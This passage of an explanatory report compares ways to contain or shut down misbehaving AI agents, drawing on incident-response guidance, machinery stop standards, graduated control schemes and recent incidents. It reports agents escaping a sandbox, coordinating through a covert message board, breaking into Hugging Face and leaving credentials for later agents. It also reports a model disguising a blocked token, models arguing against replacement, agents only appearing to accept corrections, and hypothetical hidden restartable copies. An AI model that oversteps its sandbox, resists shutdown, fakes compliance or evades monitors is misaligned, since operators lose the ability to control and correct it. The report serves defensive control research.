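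The other differences vary from agent to agent. Sanctioned states look for allies, and Hufbauer and colleagues found that the target had a powerful ally in 23% of cases where sanctions failed but only 11% of cases where they succeeded. An agent's nearest equivalent is an outside company that sells it computing time, or a person willing to run a copy. Most current agents have neither, which makes adaptation harder for them than it was for Russia. States and employees also fear collapse, prison or poverty. The experiments in which models learned they would be shut down suggest that some resist mainly because a task is unfinished, and a penalty designed to frighten would have little effect on such an agent.

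## How incident responders choose between containment and cut-off

An employer that ends a dismissed administrator's access while delivering the news is applying a rule that incident responders have worked out in more detail. Incident responders are the computer security teams that deal with intruders and malicious software inside a network. They can limit what an intruder does while they investigate, or cut the intruder off everywhere at once. Their opponents notice countermeasures and adapt, so the responders' experience is more relevant to a capable AI agent than most engineering practice.

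### Criteria for containment

The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, issued in 2012 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a standard source of advice on this choice. It treats shutting a system down, disconnecting it from the network and disabling some of its functions as alternative forms of containment, and gives six criteria for choosing between them. The table applies each criterion to the imaginary company whose coding agent, running as 200 copies, has been altering its test logs.

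| Criterion | How it applies to the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Potential damage and theft | The copies hold keys to repositories and cloud accounts, which favours a fast and complete stop |
| Need to preserve evidence | The copies' working state may explain the tampering, which favours suspension over termination |
| Availability of services | A stop costs little during routine testing, but more if a copy is halfway through updating a live product |
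| Time and resources needed | One command can stop every copy the operators know about, while removing tools one by one takes staff time |
| Effectiveness | A throttle or a removed tool contains the agent partly, and isolating every copy contains it fully |
| Duration | A throttle might serve as a workaround for a few hours, but the company eventually has to repair or remove the agent |

NIST advises organisations to choose a containment strategy in advance for each major type of incident, because these decisions are much easier with a procedure in place. A company could decide, for example, to suspend an AI that tampers with logs and to immediately isolate one that copies a credential. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which replaced the 2012 guide, also suggests letting security software take some containment steps automatically,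 such as halting an infected container (a sealed-off environment in which a program runs). Responders should still be able to choose and carry out containment by hand.

The six criteria leave out the target's reaction, which responders have to consider in practice because both a sudden stop and a partial one can make an incident worse.

### What a sudden stop can destroy

A computer loses the contents of its working memory when its power goes off. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from the cyber agencies of five countries, warns that administrators who rush to fix a compromised machine can lose this memory and other traces before anyone has copied them. NIST likewise recommends taking a snapshot of a suspect system as early as possible, before the responders' work alters it.

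Because the coding agent has been falsifying its logs, the working state of its copies may be the best evidence of what it was doing. Hard termination would erase that state, which is a reason to make the copies dormant instead.

A sudden cut can also trigger damage. NIST describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine. When responders disconnect the infected computer, the contact fails, and the program overwrites or encrypts everything on the hard drive. Tim Lloyd's code at Omega Engineering similarly did its damage after the company dismissed him. Operators who stop an agent should therefore check for running copies of it and for any scheduled jobs or background programs it set up.

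### The tip-off problem

Partial measures carry a different risk. The *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warn that some intruders watch the defenders' response and change their methods to escape it.

The five-country advisory lists common mistakes of this kind. If defenders block one of the intruder's servers, the intruder can cheaply set up another, and the defenders lose sight of what it is doing. If they reset a few passwords, the intruder probably has others or can create new ones. Both steps alert the intruder without removing its access. It may then hide its tracks or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment.

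Incident responders usually prepare quietly and then act across the whole network. In 2020, responders discovered that hackers had added malicious code to SolarWinds Orion, network software used by several US government agencies. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) sets out three phases for the worst-affected agencies. They first find out how far the intruders have got and strengthen the network. They then disconnect the whole network from the internet for three to five days, remove malicious code, rebuild machines and replace passwords, in a fixed order. Finally, they check that the removal worked. CISA warns that if the intruders have administrator credentials, fixing individual accounts or servers probably won't remove them.

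This cut-off removes connections and credentials but leaves the power on. Agencies have to keep affected computers running for as long as possible during the second phase so that the new settings reach them.

According to the trade publication MeriTalk, CISA official Jermaine Roebuck said that organisations struggle to identify the right steps and the order in which to take them. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced software that builds a removal plan from a database of countermeasures.

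Preparation also gives the intruder more time. NIST calls delayed containment dangerous because the intruder may gain more access or attack other systems, and adds that an organisation that knowingly allows this may be liable for the harm. In its guide, NIST accepts monitoring an intruder only in a sandbox, an isolated environment to which responders redirect it. The 2025 guidance repeats the warning about delay.

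The faster an opponent works, the less time operators have to prepare. CISA published its SolarWinds removal guidance about five months after it began responding. The coding agent's 200 copies do 4,800 copy-hours of work a day, so even a day of quiet observation could be harmful. But the agent's operators have an advantage over most network defenders, who face human intruders that can try again from outside. The operators control the machines the agent runs on, so they can suspend it first and investigate afterwards, unless it has moved copies or credentials elsewhere.

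The guidance doesn't rule out gradual measures that the intruder is unlikely to recognise. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advisory says responders can reduce an account's privileges to contain an attacker without alerting it. CISA also recommends adjusting security tools to slow an intruder during the investigation. A rate limit that resembles ordinary congestion would give an AI agent less warning than a message announcing that enforcement has begun.

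Secrecy also depends on where operators discuss their plans. CISA told agencies affected by the SolarWinds attack not to discuss the removal on any compromised system. Companies should likewise keep plans to shut down an agent out of any email or documents it can read. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the model learned of its planned shutdown from company emails.

### Stop categories for machinery

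Safety engineers face a similar choice with machines that can injure people. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Nearest response for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | Hard termination |
| 1 | The control system brings the machine to rest, then the power goes off | Graceful degradation that ends in termination |
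| 2 | The control system brings the machine to rest, and the power stays on | Dormancy, with the agent's state still in memory |

Throttling has no equivalent here, because a slowed machine is still moving.

A controlled stop can be safer than an immediate one. A heavy saw blade may coast for a long time after its motor loses power, but a powered brake can stop it in seconds. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, so an emergency stop always ends with the power off. For an AI agent, the equivalent of cutting the power includes revoking its credentials. A suspended agent that still holds working keys could use them as soon as a person or an automatic process resumed it.

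In many machines with a category 1 stop, a timer cuts the power after a set delay, whether or not the machine has come to rest. Operators could treat the coding agent similarly by giving each copy five minutes to finish writing to a repository, while a separate system counts down to termination. During the delay, a motor can only slow down, but 200 copies of an agent would have a combined total of almost 17 hours of running time to do something else. The operators could reduce this risk by first cutting each copy's access to everything except the repository it is writing to.

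The European Union's AI Act also addresses how a system stops. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene in their operation or interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that allows the system to "come to a halt in a safe state". The requirement applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

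Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit, so either an immediate or a controlled stop could comply. If the coding agent is halfway through converting a customer database, stopping it immediately might leave the database unusable. If it is copying credentials, letting it finish would be less safe than stopping it immediately. The article also doesn't cover what a provider should do about a system that tries to prevent the stop. It might not apply to the coding agent at all, because the Act's high-risk categories mainly cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

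### Graduated schemes for AI agents

Several recent designs for controlling AI agents favour controlled stops. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, argue that abrupt termination can corrupt an agent's state, leave important tasks unfinished or disable an agent that supervises others. They give the example of a trading agent that operators stop partway through a series of trades, leaving the bank exposed to losses that the remaining trades would have offset. Their scheme therefore has four levels of containment:

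1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and people must approve its high-risk decisions.
2. The agent finishes its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. The operators revoke certain tools, replacing them with safer versions where possible, such as read-only access.
4. The agent moves to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

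Operators would terminate the agent only for critical violations, and only if these measures had failed. More capable agents would face stricter containment for the same violation. The scheme scores an agent from 0 to 3 on each of 12 capabilities, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it remembers and carries forward). Its Agency-Risk Index is

ARI = (autonomy + adaptability + continuity) / 36

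where each term is the total of four scores. If the coding agent scored 9, 5 and 7, its index would be 21/36, or about 0.58, which would put it in the third of four risk tiers.

The objection that an abrupt shutdown leaves tasks unfinished is strongest for agents that work in real time. Software companies normally keep every saved version of their code, so the operators of a coding agent can usually discard a half-finished change. The harm from an abrupt shutdown therefore depends partly on how well the company has prepared for one.

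*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) presents a design for controlling agents that includes six ways to intervene. One of them, "rollback", returns an agent to a saved checkpoint and reverses the actions it has taken since. A company can delete a cloud server that an agent created by mistake, but it can't unsend an email. The design therefore requires explicit permission before an agent takes an action that nobody can reverse. This rule makes the agent easier to stop at any moment.

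Another of the six interventions, "narrow", removes some of an agent's permissions partway through a task and lets it continue with the rest. The coding agent might start a session with permission to read code, edit it and merge changes. If a monitor noticed suspicious edits to its logs, it could remove the permission to merge without interrupting the copy's other work. The remaining permissions must be a strict subset of the original ones, so the change can't give the agent a new ability. When one agent delegates work to another, the second can't receive any permission that the first lacks. The other four interventions pause the agent, refer a decision to someone with more authority, rewrite an action before it takes effect, or delay it until some condition holds.

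A restriction is of little use if it depends on the agent's cooperation. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a failure called "correction absorption", in which an agent formally accepts a correction but continues to behave much as before. To address this, its framework for military agents enforces restrictions from outside the agent, through software that the agent's planning can't alter.

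The framework measures human control with six scores between 0 and 1. They cover how well the agent interprets instructions, how much corrections change its behaviour, how far its beliefs differ from the operator's, how much of its allowance for irreversible actions remains, how recently it has reported its state, and how many agents in the group still respond properly. The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

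CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

This prevents five good scores from hiding a bad one. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the operators check on the agents more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. From 0.2 to 0.4, they may act only to preserve themselves, and they need explicit authorisation for each action. Below 0.2, they switch to a predefined safe behaviour and take no autonomous action.

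Sahoo illustrates this with a hypothetical mission in which eight surveillance drones receive false sensor data. The commander orders them to ignore the supposed target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The overall score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, and all eight drones lose permission to take irreversible actions. The commander then resets some of the drone's beliefs, and 12 minutes later the mission is back to normal.

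These schemes depend heavily on what kind of system their designers have in mind. At the level that permits only self-preservation, a drone would mainly stay in the air and avoid obstacles, but an agent that is resisting shutdown would be allowed the behavior its operators least want.

### The coding agent under graduated containment

The following table takes the 200-copy coding agent through the four levels proposed by Wang and colleagues, followed by termination.

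| Step | What the operators do | What the copies keep | What the copies may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Record more activity and approve each merge by hand | All tools, at full speed | New requests for approval |
| Planning freeze | Let each copy finish its task but block new plans | All tools, for the current task | Rejected plans |
| Tool restriction | Revoke merging and write access to the logs | Other tools and any credentials not yet revoked | Failed requests |
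| Isolation | Replace real tools with simulated ones | Nothing that affects real systems | Any flaws in the simulation |
| Termination | End every process and revoke all remaining credentials | Nothing | Nothing, if it comes without notice |

This sequence works well if the tampering comes from a bug. Suppose the agent's updated instructions include tidying log files, and it has been deleting lines that report failed tests. The engineers could find the mistake during closer monitoring, revoke write access to the logs and correct the instructions. The copies would continue most of their other work.

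The same sequence gives a deliberately deceptive agent a lot of time. If the operators spend 15 minutes on each of the first three steps, the copies have up to 150 copy-hours before isolation begins. The planning freeze also lets each copy finish its current task, even if it is falsifying results in that task. The agent gets two warnings before the operators revoke any tools.

The operators could avoid some of this within the scheme by revoking the most dangerous credentials at the first step and applying each restriction to all 200 copies at once. Wang and colleagues note that restricting an agent may also require revoking the permissions of any sub-agents it started, since these could otherwise still do what the agent no longer can. They also let organisations set their own thresholds for each level, so a company could make credential theft lead directly to isolation.

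### When the agent is working against its operators

MI9 is mainly meant to catch agents that drift from their goals, skip required approvals, gain excessive permissions or coordinate badly. It gives a restricted agent feedback it can understand, so that the agent doesn't get stuck repeating confused attempts. This is sensible for a faulty agent, and Thorstad's argument about shutdown requests suggests that explanations make a cooperative agent more likely to comply. Incident responders try to withhold the same information from an intruder because it reveals what they have detected. An operator who has just found falsified logs doesn't know whether the agent needs an explanation or would exploit it.

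The military framework takes more account of agents that only appear to comply. Its operators regularly send "control probes", small, harmless corrections that look the same as routine commands. An agent that can't tell probes from routine commands has to follow both or risk revealing that it resists correction. But the framework also relies on agents to report their own confidence in their beliefs, which a deceptive agent could misreport. It restores permissions when the scores recover, so an agent could cooperate until it regained them. Frameworks that ease restrictions after good behaviour therefore depend on monitoring as heavily as graduated penalties do.

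Operators could instead suspend or isolate every copy of the AI as soon as they have serious suspicions, save its state, and return permissions one at a time as they rule out problems. In the SolarWinds procedure, agencies similarly cut the network off, rebuilt it and then reconnected it. Suspending or isolating the AI first keeps much of the flexibility of a gradual response while preventing the AI from acting during the investigation.

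Suspending first means that every false alarm interrupts harmless work. Suppose only 5% of alarms involve an agent that would exploit a warning, and each suspension stops 200 copies for two hours, a loss of 400 copy-hours. For every such agent, the operators would suspend 19 harmless ones and lose 7,600 copy-hours. Suspending first is worthwhile only if the damage such an agent would do after a warning outweighs that loss on average. A company might reasonably accept these interruptions for an agent that holds the keys to its cloud accounts, but not for one that can only read code.

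Operators can also avoid alerting an agent by withholding permissions before the work starts, because an agent can't infer anything from losing a tool it never had. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) presents AgentWarden, a system that selects tools for each session according to the task. An agent asked to summarise a document isn't told about the tools for running commands or starting sub-agents, and separate software blocks any attempt to use them. Tight permissions at the start also leave operators less to remove if something goes wrong.

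### What the evaluations measured

Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. It detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% for the better of two existing monitoring systems, and stopped 57.8% of attempted violations before they were completed. However, Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and scored the results. No live agent lost a tool or had a chance to respond to the loss. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether graduated containment works better than termination. Wang and colleagues leave tests against adversaries to future work.

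The evidence for the other two schemes is also limited. Sahoo's drone mission shows how the rules fit together, but its numbers come from the scenario, not from a trial. Tallam built and tested the part of the architecture that decides permissions. It correctly limited delegated permissions in every trial and took only millionths of a second per decision, which suggests that narrowing permissions needn't slow an agent down. The full system has not yet been tested on a live agent.

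Sidik and Rokach tested AgentWarden on live agents. In a batch of 500 tasks, it blocked all 70 attempts to run system commands and all eight attempts to start new sessions. Of the 100 tasks designed to cause harm, AgentWarden blocked 38, the model refused 54, and eight got through. AgentWarden also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files. These mistaken blocks could matter during a gradual withdrawal, because agents in earlier experiments broke rules more often when an approved procedure failed.

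AgentWarden was much less effective on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and files that an agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 90.3% of 949 cases without it and 88.9% with it. Sidik and Rokach explain that the system controls which tools an agent calls, whereas these attacks work through the content those tools return. An agent that follows the hidden instructions can do harm with tools it needs for its job. The coding agent has to edit code and run tests, and it could misuse either permission without calling a forbidden tool.

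## How AI systems have been stopped, and how fast a stop can be

Most of the graduated schemes for controlling AI agents have run only in simulations or on test tasks. Evidence about how operators stop AI systems that have caused real trouble comes from news reports and companies' accounts of their own incidents.

### How often operators restrict a system

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and used a language model to classify what people did in response. They classified 6,893 of them, and most of the rest mentioned no response. In 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the database, someone restricted the system, for example by disabling a feature, taking the system offline or pausing its use in one country. Legal or regulatory action was more common, at 33.5% to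 44.6%.

These figures don't show how often operators withdrew a system completely. Popchanovska and colleagues group restrictions by whether they apply to the system itself or to where people use it, so a full shutdown and a small adjustment can fall into the same group. One of their examples is OpenAI adding break reminders to ChatGPT. Each entry also relies on a single news article, which may have appeared before the operator acted. On the other hand, some articles may report restrictions that operators announced but never carried out.

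In one case from the databases, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI in 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the problems and restored the service that spring. Italian users lost access abruptly, but the model kept running for everyone else. The databases also cover systems that can't respond to a restriction, such as facial recognition, so they show how readily operators restrict AI but provide little evidence about whether AI systems resist.

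### OpenAI's staged response to its own agents

The best-documented case of stopping agents that were evading their restrictions occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they turned an internal server that supplied software packages into a message board. They also used the server to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work.

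OpenAI gives the dates of its response in a technical report on the incident.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it | Everything |
| July 5–6 | Took the package server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server with tighter limits | The evaluations, which resumed on July 7 |
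| July 20 | Stopped and then blocked ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut network access | Other work using the same models |
| July 23 | Reported that it had shut down all work using the family of research models that includes the main attacker, and locked their weights | One rarely used version that staff had missed |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives | The missed version |
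| July 29 | Found and stopped the missed version | The weights, in restricted storage |

The restrictions of July 5 and 6 resembled graceful degradation, since OpenAI removed particular credentials and routes and let the evaluations continue. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, although the leaders of the response didn't yet understand its importance. By July 8, agents had built a new board by writing messages into folder names, and had regained access to the internet. These agents came from new runs, so they may not have known that earlier agents had lost anything. But OpenAI notes that their model had trained while the old board existed. If the model learned the tactic then, removing a tool could do little to stop it, because the tendency was in the weights.

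Ending the runs didn't solve the problem either. Activity fell sharply on July 12 and 13 as many runs finished, including those of the attack's main coordinators. But earlier agents, whether or not they meant to help later ones, had left keys and code in storage that other agents could read without a password. On July 19, agents running a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

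OpenAI took 32 days from the alert on June 27 to stop every version it knew about, and ten days from a second alert on July 19. It stopped the evaluation itself within about a day of the second alert. Most of the delay therefore came before OpenAI decided to act. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, had warned that AI companies had no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response.

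### Towards automatic shutdown

Under the new rules in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitoring software reads the agents' reasoning and pages staff when it detects dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and a mechanism to end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert.

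Under these rules, uncertainty among staff now leads to a pause, whereas in June it let the evaluation continue. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so agents could have about an hour before a pause. For 500 agents, that is 500 agent-hours, although they wouldn't ordinarily know that the hour had started. In July, agents went from controlling one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A pause within an hour would probably have been fast enough, especially since OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach.

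Automatic shutdown still depends on detecting the misbehavior. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. OpenAI has been extending its monitoring, and by November it covered most uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But an agent that expects automatic termination has a stronger reason to hide its reasoning from the monitor.

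### Anthropic's withdrawal of internet access

Anthropic responded to a series of smaller incidents by suspending one ability, live internet access, for all its internal evaluations. In October 2026 it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

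An agent that starts an evaluation after this change never had live access, so it loses nothing and gets no warning. But its task may still require the internet, and such tasks contributed to the trouble at OpenAI. On May 8, an agent without internet access couldn't open the links in its task, so it tried to reach them by attacking the package server. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed but couldn't reach. This was the first message on the board.

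Impossible tasks still mattered in July. OpenAI says that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Operators who withdraw internet access should therefore also withdraw the tasks that depend on it. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when they recognise that a task is broken.

### What is known about the models' reactions

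There seems to be no public record of how the models in these cases reacted to the enforcement. OpenAI's account of its response lists what staff shut down but doesn't describe any agent noticing the shutdown or trying to avoid it. Wijk and colleagues studied events only up to July 13, a week before OpenAI stopped the evaluation.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. A newer OpenAI model, trained to work for long periods, often kept trying. It once spent an hour finding a way to post its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on the company's internal messaging system. When security software blocked an access token, the model disguised the token to get past the software.

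OpenAI paused internal access to this model, trained it to remember instructions better, and added monitoring that can pause a session. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is an example of suspending a model and bringing it back, but it doesn't show whether the suspension affected the model's behaviour, because OpenAI changed the training and monitoring at the same time.

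The agents that attacked Hugging Face prepared for interruptions, but many were willing to sacrifice their own runs. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents built automatic alerts to tell the board when waves of resets hit their computing environments. Some left code that would send information to the board after their runs ended. Others recruited agents with little budget left, persuading them to try experiments that risked ruining their own tasks. Several of the recruits crashed or ended their own runs while supplying useful information to the rest.

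The recruits had little to lose, like a nearly defeated side in the bargaining models, but they helped other agents instead of prolonging their own runs, so a simple drive to keep running doesn't explain their behavior. Threatening such an agent with termination would probably achieve little, and throttling it might even make it more willing to take risks for the group. However, these budgets ran down as a normal part of the test, and many of the agents already believed they couldn't complete their tasks honestly. Agents might react differently if people cut their budgets as a penalty.

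### Planned retirement and preserved weights

Companies also stop models that haven't misbehaved, usually with notice. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, so they can move their work to another model. A model that can search the web or read its user's email could also learn the retirement date. When the company keeps the weights, retirement is the routine practice closest to dormancy.

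Anthropic's 2025 commitments cover its public models and any others that it deploys for significant internal use. One reason it gives is the risk that models may act to avoid shutdown. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It preferred ethical means, but resorted to misconduct when the scenario left it no ethical option. Anthropic says it can reduce this risk partly through training and partly by handling real retirements in ways that models are less likely to find concerning.

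Anthropic also promises to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement. Claude Opus 3 expressed interest in continuing to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter and kept it available to paying users. The interviews tell a model that it is about to stop, but it can only answer questions in response. This makes them a safe way to give notice but a poor test of what a model with tools would do. Earlier experiments on whether the permanence of a shutdown matters to models had mixed results, so it is uncertain whether preserving the weights reduces resistance to shutdown.

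In July, OpenAI put a misbehaving model into something close to dormancy. It moved the affected versions to restricted storage and removed the copies elsewhere. It did this for security and made no commitment to resume the model. Anthropic's commitments to preserve weights might not cover such a model either, because only a few people at OpenAI used it. Such commitments are clearest for models that a company has already judged safe enough to release. An experimental model is more likely to need an emergency stop, and there is less assurance about what will happen to it afterwards.

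### Why authorities can't count on cutting the power

In all these cases, a company controlled the machines its models ran on. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider what US authorities could do if a company lost that control. They conclude that officials couldn't lawfully cut an AI's electricity fast enough. In their scheme, cutting the power is the last of six steps, each of which can fail.

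| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnecting it and revoking credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
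| Shutting down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Forcing network companies to cut it off | Internet and network companies | Officials miss one of the routes, or lack suitable legal powers |
| Cutting grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

A dangerous model can be hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Even if officials find the right building and cut its grid connection, backup power may keep it running, as happened when data centres lost grid power in two recent events. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the most realistic way to force a shutdown is through the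 courts, which takes time.

Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, creates credentials for itself and sends the firm false logs. The model's original developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over the machines.

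A legal process could give this agent days of notice, while it still has all its computing power, if it can read the firm's email or follow the case. A failed power cut could also warn the agent, which might notice that the building had switched to backup power. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before officials detect it and issue an order.

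### Escalating in scale without slowing down

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts emergency measures by how much they would harm society. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict wider networks or computing infrastructure. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

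Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. If many agents are interacting too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers should separate them immediately, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices collapse. The breakers should be easy to reset. If an AI is deliberately working against people, the authorities should escalate in steps, get higher-level approval for more severe measures, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

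This advice recommends the slower response for the opponent that can make the most use of the extra time. Incident responders usually do the reverse with intruders, preparing quietly and then cutting off all access at once. Gruetzemacher argues for escalation mainly because large shutdowns do damage and need political authorisation, so authorities could escalate in scale while still acting abruptly at each level. For example, they could isolate one data centre completely and without notice before considering a regional network shutdown. That would work well if the AI ran only in that data centre, but any copies elsewhere would have time to prepare for the next step.

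An AI could also prepare to restart when a shutdown ends. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights across many home devices and leaves a program to follow the news and restart it when reports suggest that authorities are relaxing their restrictions. This is hypothetical and would require access to a great many devices, but it is a reason to search for hidden copies before restoring service.

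### When a stop misses some copies

Suppose the operators of the coding agent shut down 180 of its 200 copies and miss the other 20. Although the 180 copies stop abruptly, the stop is gradual for the group as a whole, which keeps as much total capacity as if the operators had throttled all 200 copies to a tenth. After a throttle, the operators would still control that capacity, but here they may believe that nothing is still running. The 20 remaining copies continue at full speed with any credentials that still work, and their notice window lasts until someone finds them.

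Such misses are easy to make with large groups. If each copy independently has a 99% chance of stopping, the chance that all 200 stop is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With 1,200 agents, even a 99.9% chance for each leaves only about a 30% chance of stopping them all. In practice, misses probably cluster, since one forgotten server may run many copies. Complete stops would then be more common than these figures suggest, but each failure would leave more copies running. The version that OpenAI missed kept running for six days after the company reported that the rest of that model family had been shut down.

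The surviving copies could learn of the stop when others no longer reply or when a shared key fails. The alerts that agents built at OpenAI to report waves of resets could have given the same warning. Surviving copies can then expect the operators to stop them next, and they still have the means to resist, which is the most dangerous position in the bargaining models. A copy that cares only about its own task loses nothing when the others stop, but it still learns that it may be stopped too. An agent that is willing to stop would not act on the warning.

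Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, but warn that these may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Copies outside the developer's systems are especially hard to stop. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control models during use and finds that commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15. Controls that depend on a provider's platform are much less effective when someone runs downloadable weights on private hardware.

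Operators can miss fewer copies of a misbehaving AI by stopping a whole account instead of working through a list of agents. Axios describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Halting the whole account would also interrupt harmless agents.

Operators can also make an AI's continued operation depend on permission that expires. If a separate system renews the coding agent's credentials every ten minutes, the operators can cut off even copies they don't know about by ending the renewals. A copy would usually get no warning before its credentials failed. This wouldn't affect keys that the agent had stolen or created for itself, so the operators would also have to search for those. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed a hardware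 version, in which advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence. Countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to build the mechanism into all of them, and copies on older chips would keep running.
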